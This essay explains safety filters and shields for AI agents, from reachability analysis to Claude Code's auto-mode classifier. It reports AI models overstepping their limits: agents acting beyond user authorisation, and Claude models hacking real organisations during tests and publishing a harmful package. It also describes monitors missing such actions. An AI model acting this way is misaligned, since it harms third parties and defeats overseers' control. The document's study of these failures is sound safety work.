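# Safety filters for superhuman agents when people cannot specify the danger

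## What must people supply before a safety filter can work?

A safety filter is a component outside an AI agent that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces those it classes as unsafe. An agent is an AI system that repeatedly chooses actions that change its surroundings. Control engineers developed safety filters for robots, aircraft and cars. More recently, researchers have begun to fit them around agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents now make purchases, write software and operate websites.

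Engineers can prove that some safety filters will keep an agent out of danger however badly its training went. The proof relies on people to supply a description of how the agent's surroundings behave, a definition of danger, and something safe for the agent to do instead. People can supply all three for a robot vacuum cleaner, but it is far less clear whether they can for an agent that is better than they are at its work. The value of the guarantee depends on whether they can.

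### The agent and its filter

The usual description of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each moment the world is in some *state*, which contains the information needed to predict what can happen next, such as a robot's position and speed and the obstacles around it. The agent picks an *action*, and the world moves to a new state. Because chance often plays a part, the description gives a *transition probability* for each state that might follow. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to earn as much reward as possible. Mathematicians call this model a Markov decision process.

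*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this description to language-model agents. For a shopping assistant, the state includes the money in the user's bank account. An action is a piece of text, such as a command to click a button. The transition includes the purchase and the fall in the balance.

A safety filter checks an agent's chosen action before it is carried out. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed the many existing designs and found a common structure. A monitor tests the proposed action, an intervention rule determines what happens if the action fails, and a fallback policy aims only to stay safe. In the simplest design, the intervention rule is a switch that lets the agent's action through if it passes and otherwise hands control to the fallback policy. Such a filter needs no knowledge of the task, so engineers can design it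 separately and use the same one with many agents.

### Working backwards from failure

A *shield* is a safety filter that engineers compute from an explicit model of the environment and a formal statement of what must not happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the technique to learning agents. The computation begins with the *failure set*, the states in which the harm has already happened, such as those where a car has gone over a cliff or a tank has overflowed. A filter that only blocked actions leading directly into this set would often act too late. Hsu and colleagues point out that a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it is already unsafe, even though it has not hit anything.

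A toy case shows how the computation finds such states. A car drives along a row of squares towards a cliff, and braking cuts its speed by one square per second before each move. At speed 2 with no clear squares ahead, the car goes over the edge even if it brakes, so that state is lost. At speed 3 with two clear squares, braking brings the car to speed 2 with none, so that state is lost as well. At speed 4 with five clear squares, braking leads to speed 3 with two, so the car will go over the edge whatever the driver does, even though nothing looks wrong yet. With six clear squares, it could still stop. The computation continues in this way, marking every state that has no safe way out, until it finds no new ones.

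The marked states and the failure set together form the *backward reachable tube*. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the definition for systems that move continuously. A state x belongs to the tube if, whatever the controller does, some disturbance such as a gust of wind can bring the system into the failure set within the period considered. To find these states they use a function ℓ that measures the distance to the failure set and is zero or negative inside it. They then look for the value

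V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ on the path from x.

V(x) measures the closest the system comes to failure when the controller does its best against the worst luck, and the tube consists of the states where V(x) ≤ 0. The computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit for general systems at about six continuous variables. Park and Tu train a neural network to approximate V, which works for larger systems, but the approximation carries no guarantee without further checks.

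When a shield has a finite list of states, the limits on the agent can be worked out exactly, including rules that nobody wrote down. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must not overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent therefore may not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second would bring a tank at 94 litres to the forbidden 100 if no water flowed out. Well away from the limits, the shield leaves the agent free to learn how to save energy.

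In many environments almost every action carries some tiny chance of harm, and a shield that tolerated none would block nearly everything. Designers then set a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that computes a risk for each action a in each state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the transition probability, and m(s′) is the smallest probability of harm that any policy could achieve from s′. The risk is therefore the chance of harm if the agent takes this action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds the threshold, which is 0.05 in the sample code. If every available action is over the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one.

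### What the filter takes as given

A safety filter takes as given how the environment behaves, what counts as danger, and which fallback action is safe. Together, these make up its *safety model*.

For the tank, the environment part is little more than the flow rates. In general it takes much more work, and Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models a formidable challenge even with their software. To keep the computation small, the model includes only the features of the world that are relevant to the safety property, so the designer has to know which features those are.

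The definition of danger may also leave out real harms. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) distinguish the privileged failure set, the states in which a critical human need actually goes unmet, from the inferred failure set, the states that the AI system assesses as possible failures. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot that produces a racist remark may be unable to detect the hurt it causes. They prove that a filter keeps the system out of the inferred set if the monitor rates the starting point as safe and correctly predicts whether the fallback would succeed, and if the people involved behave within assumed bounds. The theorem does not cover harms outside the inferred set.

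Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose the *fallback action* and suggest doing nothing or braking. Doing nothing works for a vacuum cleaner but not for a flying drone, which falls if its motors stop. Most filters for language-model agents fall back on refusal, but Pandya and colleagues object that refusal can itself cause harm, as when an agent causes a crash by declining to steer a fast car away from an obstacle. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem allows for a clumsy fallback, though the filter must then intervene more often. It does not allow for one that people wrongly believe is safe, because then the monitor's prediction is wrong too.

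The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as this safety model assumes. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the computation as a game between the shield and the environment. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game enters a "paradise state", in which the shield has permanently won. The proof needs some such rule because no shield can be correct in an environment that may break any assumption. But if the pipe delivers 3 litres a second, which the model excludes, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid.

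According to Hsu and colleagues, a formal guarantee states the conditions under which a system will not suffer a particular class of failure, so they reject the complaint that such guarantees chase an impossible absolute safety. Engineers do not regard this dependence on conditions as a flaw. Makers of self-driving cars call the conditions an operational design domain, which may specify the type of road, the weather and the time of day. If the car fails inside its domain, some stated assumption must have been false. Researchers in guaranteed safe AI hope to extend conditional proofs of this kind to far more general systems. This defence works where people can list the conditions and check that they hold, but it is of little use to someone who cannot tell that a condition has failed.

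Designers who are unsure about the environment can widen the model until almost nothing would violate it. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case, a model that no observation could refute because it allows any next state. Under that model, failure is always possible at the next step, so every state lies in the backward reachable tube and the filter has no safe action to offer. In a milder version of the problem, early self-driving prototypes would settle for the off-ramp when they could not find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. A filter's tendency to block actions that are in fact safe is called *conservatism*, and ignorance about the environment tends to increase it.

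### A correct shield from a wrong model

Suppose an agent has to walk 20 steps along a cliff edge, though at any step it could turn inland, where it cannot fall. The designers set a risk threshold of 5% per step, and they think the agent has a 1% chance of falling at each step along the edge.

The safest thing to do after any step is to turn inland, so the modeled risk of one more step along the edge is just the 1% chance of slipping. The shield therefore allows each of the twenty steps. Over the whole path, the model predicts a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of falling. But the rock is looser than the designers thought. The true slip rate is 10%, so the real chance of falling is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The software has no bug and nobody tampered with it, but its calculations relied on the wrong slip rate. If the designers had entered the true rate, the shield would have blocked the first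 step.

Even if the model is right, 18% is well above 5%, because risk accumulates and a limit on each action does not limit the total. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the standard designs and constructs shields that do limit the total by taking account of the path so far. On the cliff, a shield with a 5% cap on the whole walk would allow at most five steps along the edge at the modeled slip rate of 1% per step, because 1 − 0.99⁵ is 4.9%. This shield would still fail to enforce its cap if the modeled slip rate were wrong. If the true rate were 10% per step, the same five steps would carry a 41% chance of a fall.

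When a specification bounds the total risk, a shield that observes only the agent's current state also cannot be both safe and free of unnecessary interference, even if its model is perfect. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example, retold here with two rooms. A coin toss sends the agent into one of the rooms, each of which has a safe door and a fatal door, and the specification tolerates death with probability one half. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one room meets the specification, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the agent. Because the shield observes only the current room, it can stop the second policy only by blocking the fatal door in at least one room, which also blocks a policy that was within the limit.

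The cliff calculation assumes that slips are independent. Suppose instead that the ledge is icy one day in ten, and that the walker always slips on icy days and never on others. The average rate would still be 10% per step, but only one walk in ten would end in a fall. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, find that errors in language-model agents are correlated across steps, since each step builds on the agent's own earlier output. For such agents, a per-step error rate gives limited information about the whole run, and designers who multiply per-step rates as if errors were independent add another wrong assumption to the model.

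Pranger and Könighofer ran an experiment with a similar layout. Their agent crosses a grid of slippery tiles beside lava, with a slip probability of 0.1. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept it away from the lava, with only a few violations. Without a shield, the agent learned the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The result supports the method, but it does not test what happens when the model is wrong, because the software generates the shield's model from the environment's definition, so the two always match. Outside a simulation, somebody has to write the model, or the filter has to learn the transition probabilities from experience.

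### Why capability strains the safety model

A wrong slip rate in the safety model is a fairly mild error, because someone could measure the rock and correct it. With a more capable agent, the model is more likely to be missing whole entries.

In the water tank example, the agent might also have access to email. If it found that higher pressure would save energy, it could write to the waterworks and get the inflow raised to 3 litres a second. At 93 litres, the shield would still let the agent open the valve. Within three seconds, another 9 litres would come in and the tank would overflow. The shield would not have checked the email, because its list of actions includes only opening and closing the valve. The designers also left the pressure in the pipe out of the shield's model, because it was irrelevant to safety until the agent found a way to change it.

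An existing error in the risk model also does more harm when the agent is more skilled. Dangerous actions are often shortcuts, and an agent that searches the permitted actions thoroughly is more likely to find the ones whose risk the model understates. For example, a clumsy agent wandering on a clifftop would seldom take twenty steps in a row along the edge, but a competent agent would if the edge were the fastest route.

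Training an agent behind a shield can remove a possible second line of defence, the agent's own caution. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a version in which the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent receives the resulting reward as if its own choice had earned it. The best policy can then include unsafe choices, so the agent never has to learn to avoid them. This causes no trouble as long as the shield stays on and its model is right, but if the model is wrong, the agent may have learned no caution that could make up for the error.

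Bajcsy and Fisac expect the manual design of harm prevention to become "increasingly untenable" as AI advances. They propose using stronger models to identify potential harms, so that safety assurances grow along with capability. This may well work for the environment part of the safety model, where predictions can be compared with what happens. For the definition of danger, it depends on whether the inferred failure set grows towards the real one, and checking that requires somebody who can tell how the two sets differ.

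### Three kinds of harm

Some harm is *describable*, meaning that people can define it before the agent acts. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above their monthly cost of living. The failure set is every balance below that figure, and the distance to it is an amount of money. Engineers can build a filter from these if they also have a model of how purchases change the balance.

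*Recognisable harm* is harm that people cannot define in advance but can identify when they see it. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, the chatbot suggests putting a bowl in the microwave, and the child uses a metal one. Any adult who saw this would know what was wrong, but few would have thought to write it down beforehand, and a list that included metal bowls would still miss many other household accidents. Bajcsy and Fisac name several ways besides explicit rules that an AI system might learn about such harms: the common sense in its training data, a user's direct feedback about something like a severe allergy, and inference from how a particular person behaves. These can work without a complete list, but they rely on people having recognised the harm when they encountered it.

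*Unrecognisable harm* is harm that people fail to identify even when shown the action and its result. For example, an agent might write the program that generates a bank's encryption keys. The keys pass every statistical test for randomness that the bank runs, but anyone who knows a certain secret number can predict them. The bank's reviewers read the code, inspect the keys and approve both. The damage may surface years later as a theft that nobody connects with the program, or never surface.

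Which kind a harm belongs to depends on what people know. A specialist in cryptography might have caught what the bank's reviewers missed, and once people have recognised an accident, they can often describe it and add it to the list. But for a given set of people at a given time, the kind of harm determines what they can contribute to the safety model. They can write a rule against a low bank balance. They can label the metal bowl as dangerous if someone shows it to them in time or a simulation produces it first. In the case of the encryption keys, they would label the program "safe", so a filter that learned from their judgements would let it through.

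## How well do written rules and human approval work on today's agents?

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many already work behind safety filters. Their makers rely on written rules and on people who approve or reject actions, rather than trying to model everything a command might do, as a shield would require. The coding agent Claude Code is a useful case because its maker, Anthropic, has published measurements of both the rules and human approval.

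Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automatic filter called auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every subscription plan.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

When an agent asks a person to approve every action, nobody has to define danger in advance. The user only has to recognise a bad action on seeing it, but this requires checking each one. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and attributed this to *approval fatigue*, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve.

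A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work. They were evidently willing to object when the question seemed worth their time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited. A reviewer who gets five requests reads each one, but by the three-hundredth is approving them without reading, so requesting approval more often can make a filter work less well.

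Some developers who review code carefully also approve their agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the figure may not carry over to developers in general. This matters because a deleted file or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code that the developer later reviews.

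Some approval prompts don't tell even an attentive reader enough to judge the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first checks each action against an allowlist. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without further checks. Edits inside the project folder do too, because developers normally keep earlier versions there and can review the changes. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that judges each action before it runs.

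The classifier starts with a fast check that gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the check passes an action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step before it decides. This second check takes more computation and is meant to allow harmless actions that the fast check would have blocked.

Both checks apply more than twenty block rules written in ordinary language. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier also compares the action with what the user asked for, and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code).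 The agent prepares to delete branches on a shared server, and the classifier blocks the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The definition of danger is therefore only partly written down. Anthropic can list harms such as mass deletion, but the classifier has to work out from the conversation what each user has consented to.

Developers can ask a language model to apply rules that simpler software could not enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write for Claude Code with its built-in permission settings. By an automated count, the settings could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns do not inspect. A language model can try to apply such a rule, but nobody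 can prove that it will do so correctly.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user, so its last fallback is the human approval it was built to replace.

### What the classifier missed

For its March 2026 results, Anthropic ran the filter on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. Adding the reasoning check made the filter much less conservative, cutting that share to 0.4%, but it also raised the *miss rate*, the share of dangerous actions that a filter lets through, from 6.6% to 17%. These misses can add up over a long session.

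The 17% miss rate is about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The way Anthropic gathered the cases matters more, because the set includes only actions that an employee had refused or that a person or system flagged afterwards. Harmful actions that went unnoticed are not among the 52, so the miss rate doesn't account for them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. When one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The written list of dangers had held up fairly well in these misses, but nobody could write down how to judge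 consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode on requests that left the target, scope or risk deliberately unclear.

A classifier can also go wrong because it does not know what an action will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same cleanup command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code with its entire history in another, because each project defines what "clean" means. A filter that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases. The information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, which *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes as a problem that agents add to older permission screens.

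*Shall We Approve?* addresses this with a system that runs the command in a sealed container, lists the effects for a language model to judge, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects them. On 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that destroyed a file, the system let the harm through 7.8% of the time, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. It wrongly blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six was auto mode, but it used another company's model as its classifier, so the comparison does not measure the product Anthropic ships. By August, Anthropic had also begun giving its own classifier more of the missing information, such as whether a code repository is public.

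A trial run is a good substitute for a model of the environment when the system can undo the action, for example by restoring a deleted file. The system cannot recall a sent email, so it cuts off the network during the trial. For actions that would have effects outside the computer, it can only report what the agent attempted.

### People against the classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study comparing how often people and its classifier block dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

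The testers also got worse during a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If Anthropic had used the same testers to check the commands the classifier let through, and they had behaved in the same way, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

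The vendor ran this study itself, on a product it was about to make the default. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and a developer guarding a company's live database might well read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Agents took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the previous result, but Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, and a language model graded the sessions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation of another result in the same announcement, on how well auto mode resists malicious instructions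 hidden in what an agent reads.

People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved or rejected every action stopped 59.6% of these oversteps. But they had only 18 decisions to make, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions overstepped. The 13.6% in Anthropic's study therefore describes people who face a long run of technical prompts, nearly all harmless, rather than a fixed limit on human vigilance.

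Even with better prompts, people approve many actions that overstep. For another group in Yan's experiment, a model let some routine actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. A further group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions referred to them. Overall, this group stopped only about 40% of the overstepping actions. Some of these approvals may have reflected what people wanted, since nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to phone the airport. Still, most participants would not commit to a definition of danger, even for shopping and email.

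Anthropic's study had to use clearly dangerous commands, because otherwise nobody could have scored the answers. Most testers would presumably have refused these commands if they had stopped to read them. The gap between 13.6% and 89% therefore mainly reflects inattention to harms that people can describe, and the classifier has a large advantage there. A study of this design could not include a harm that people can't recognise, such as the predictable encryption keys, unless somebody already knew the answer.

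### When the account of the environment is false

Auto mode also depends on what people tell it about the agent's surroundings. By default it trusts only the user's current project, and users can add the websites, storage and organisations that they consider their own. If they get this wrong, the classifier will apply its rules using false information about the surroundings.

Something similar happened in tests of Claude models' hacking ability that Anthropic ran without auto mode. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, disclosed that the models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had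 left it connected. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from the previous January.

People had given the models a false statement about the internet, and none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. In the January incident, the command for abandoning the task was also broken. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to use it after finding that it could no longer reach its target, then tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into a stranger's machine. A working command might have made a real difference. When Anthropic replayed another of the incidents with a working way to give up, the model always used it within four steps of finding its target gone.

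In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had arguably been reasonable to believe the false account they were given. By September, it had changed its mind and found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task.

The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the run, one at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly identified about 1% as real. In replays, hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but hardly changed what it did. Only an explicit statement that the machine it was contacting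 was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated alternative.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site saying that the model had no permission cut this to 23%, and a message from the operator cut it to zero. Accurate instructions would probably have prevented much of the harm. But both models had information that should have led them to question their instructions, and neither acted on it.

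Anthropic then checked what auto mode would have done in the three July incidents. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, which Anthropic believes would have been enough to stop the harm. It would have denied only 7% of the actions by the other model, an internal research system. Anthropic tentatively suggests that this run looked like an ordinary exercise, and that the classifier had instructions not to block intended exercise activity. If so, the filter let most of the actions through because its instructions reflected a human mistake.

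A separate monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it could not. The talk of a simulation in the reasoning led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. This result supports Anthropic's earlier decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier in auto mode, so that they cannot influence its decisions. However, hiding the explanations does not correct errors in the instructions that people give the classifier.

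The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the intrusions, and the January incident came to light only in August. Breaking into a stranger's computer is an easy harm to describe, and any of the people who set up the tests could have written a rule against it, but they did not know that strangers' computers were within reach.

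## Can a shield be learned when nobody knows how the environment behaves?

The people who ran Anthropic's hacking tests unknowingly gave the models a false description of the environment. Designers can rely less on people's descriptions if they estimate the transition probabilities from data and compute the shield from those estimates. Several research groups have proved guarantees for these shields, but the guarantees depend on how much data the designers have. Outside a simulator, an agent may have to take dangerous actions to collect that data.

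### From samples to a shield

The simplest estimate of a probability is the observed frequency. Suppose the designers of the cliff walk watch ten steps along the edge and see no slips. They would estimate the chance of a slip as zero, and a shield that used this estimate would let the agent walk along the edge forever. But if the true slip rate is 10% per step, ten steps pass without a slip about 35% of the time.

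In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues replace the single estimate of each transition probability with a range and plan for the worst value in it. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator and count how often each next state follows. From the counts they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability, for each transition. If the walker slips once in 100 steps, the 95% interval for the slip rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. With 10 slips in 1,000 steps, it narrows to about 0.5% to 1.8%.

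For designers to have 95% confidence that all the shield's intervals are right at once, each interval must be much more reliable than 95%, and therefore wider. One test environment, a Pacman game, has 4,624 states and therefore more than 21 million pairs of states that an action might connect. If the designers do not know which of these transitions are possible, each interval must have less than a one in 400 million chance of being wrong.

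The next step is to assume the worst. The computation imagines an adversary that picks the most harmful probabilities the intervals allow. For each state s, it looks for the lowest probability of harm that the agent can guarantee against this adversary:

β(s) = min over actions, max over allowed probabilities μ, of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and β is 1 wherever the harm has already happened.

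Finally, the shield limits the agent's total risk, not just the risk of each step, by giving it a risk budget for the whole run, such as 5%. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that might follow. No state may receive less than its β, and the expected budget after the action, under the adversary's probabilities, may not exceed the current budget.

Suppose the designers observe a 1% slip rate on the cliff and cap the risk of the whole walk at 5%. With 100 samples, the worst-case slip rate is 5.4%, so the shield doesn't allow an agent with a fixed plan to take any steps along the edge. It allows two steps with 1,000 samples and four with 10,000, and would allow five if the designers knew the rate was exactly 1%. The shield becomes less conservative because more samples narrow the interval around the same 1% estimate.

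### What the guarantee promises

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a shield *sound* if every policy it permits keeps the probability of harm within the limit. They call it *optimal* if, for every safe policy, it permits one that earns as much reward. They prove that their shield is sound, and that it is optimal up to a small error under some technical conditions.

Both results hold for the worst case within the intervals, so the shield may block a policy that is safe in the real environment. This loss shrinks towards zero as samples accumulate. Soundness carries over to the real environment if every interval contains the true probability. With 95% confidence in the intervals and a 5% limit on harm, there is up to a 5% chance that some interval misses the true probability, and in that case the theorem puts no limit on the harm.

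The team tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The robust shields stayed within the limit on harm. Agents using them earned little when there were few samples, but with more samples their rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that the method could not produce a shield, even though the limit allowed the ghost to catch Pacman in half of all games. Agents whose shields used plain frequencies often earned more, but they frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, which can expose a bad shield but cannot confirm a 5% limit, so the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof.

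The proof also requires knowing which transitions are possible, and sampling alone cannot establish this. Even if a transition has never occurred in 20,000 trials, the interval for its probability still extends above zero. The designers must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability that every real transition exceeds. With such a minimum, they can rule out an unseen transition once the ones they have seen leave too little probability for it. But if the water tank's designers wrongly list a rise in the inflow to 3 litres a second as impossible, the shield will not account for it, however many samples they take.

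### Exploring while staying safe

In a simulator, an agent can hit a bomb thousands of times without harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose accidents matter even while it is learning. Its designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent starts with very wide intervals for these probabilities, and after every 1,000 episodes the system updates the intervals and computes a new shield.

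The designers could instead use only records of past behaviour. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with similar intervals and the same worst-case assumption. Using only these records adds no new risk, but the intervals stay wide for any action that the records seldom include.

An agent that collects its own data faces a conflict between safety and exploration. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A worst-case shield blocks the action. The agent then gathers no more data about it, so the interval does not narrow and the action stays blocked, even if its true risk is acceptable. An optimistic shield, which assumes the lowest risk in the interval, would allow the action. The agent would soon have better data, but it might be running a 30% risk in the meantime.

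Brorholt and colleagues keep the worst-case shield but let the agent ignore it 5% of the time and pick at random from all its actions, including the blocked ones. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five test environments.

In most of the environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many accidents during training as a shield given the true probabilities. In a task that rewards the agent for passing checkpoints near a gravity well, the shielded agent's final policy was unsafe in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99.2% for an agent trained without a shield, though the unshielded agent also earned far more reward.

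Assuming the worst did not always make the agent safer. In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, its final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found an imperfect route early and kept using it, so the data made that route look safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one might have existed.

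The results also depended on how far ahead the shield looked. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose danger comes later, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road and came to harm in 40.1% of episodes. With a shield that looked 100 steps ahead, it took the safe road.

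### Learning the risk directly

Other methods learn how dangerous each action is without learning the transition probabilities. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a *cost function*, separate from the task reward, that scores how unsafe a state or action is. It trains a *critic*, a neural network that predicts the total cost that will follow from an action if the agent then behaves as safely as it can. The agent has a budget for its expected total cost. If its plan would exceed the budget, the shield makes the agent more likely, or certain, to take the action that the critic rates safest.

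Because the critic can be wrong, the guarantee includes an allowance for its errors:

expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ).

Here Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ, a number just below 1, sets how much weight later costs receive. If γ is 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which was the entire budget in four of the six test tasks.

To find Δ, the designers would have to know the true costs that the critic is meant to estimate. The largest error may also be in a situation the agent has rarely encountered. The theorem therefore shows how a critic's mistakes lead to harm, but designers cannot use it to certify a particular agent unless someone can bound those mistakes. It also applies to the average cost, so individual runs can exceed the budget.

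ProSh did fairly well on simulated robots. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training in two tasks that involved moving fast, and after a short initial period in two that involved driving in circles. In one of the two tasks where a robot had to get past hazards to reach a goal, the researchers rated all but one method unsafe, and that one earned almost no reward.

A critic can also build on rules that people have written. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, start with rules that give the probability that the next move is safe. Their critic learns from experience how these probabilities combine over a longer manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction. On the larger of two street maps, where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours, a critic trained in advance kept violations close to zero.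 With a critic that had to learn during the task, some violations still occurred as part of the learning, but 87% fewer than with an unshielded agent using the same manoeuvres.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. The system uses recordings of an agent's runs to learn a Markov chain, a table of how likely each situation is to follow another. For a household agent that might leave a stove unattended, each situation is defined by whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The system intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

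Without the monitor, the agent completed 59.4% of household tasks, and 40.6% ended unsafely. The strictest setting, which stopped the agent at any sign of risk, reduced unsafe outcomes to 2.6% but also reduced completed tasks to 10.4%. When the monitor warned the agent instead of stopping it, 14.1% of tasks ended unsafely and the agent completed 47.7%.

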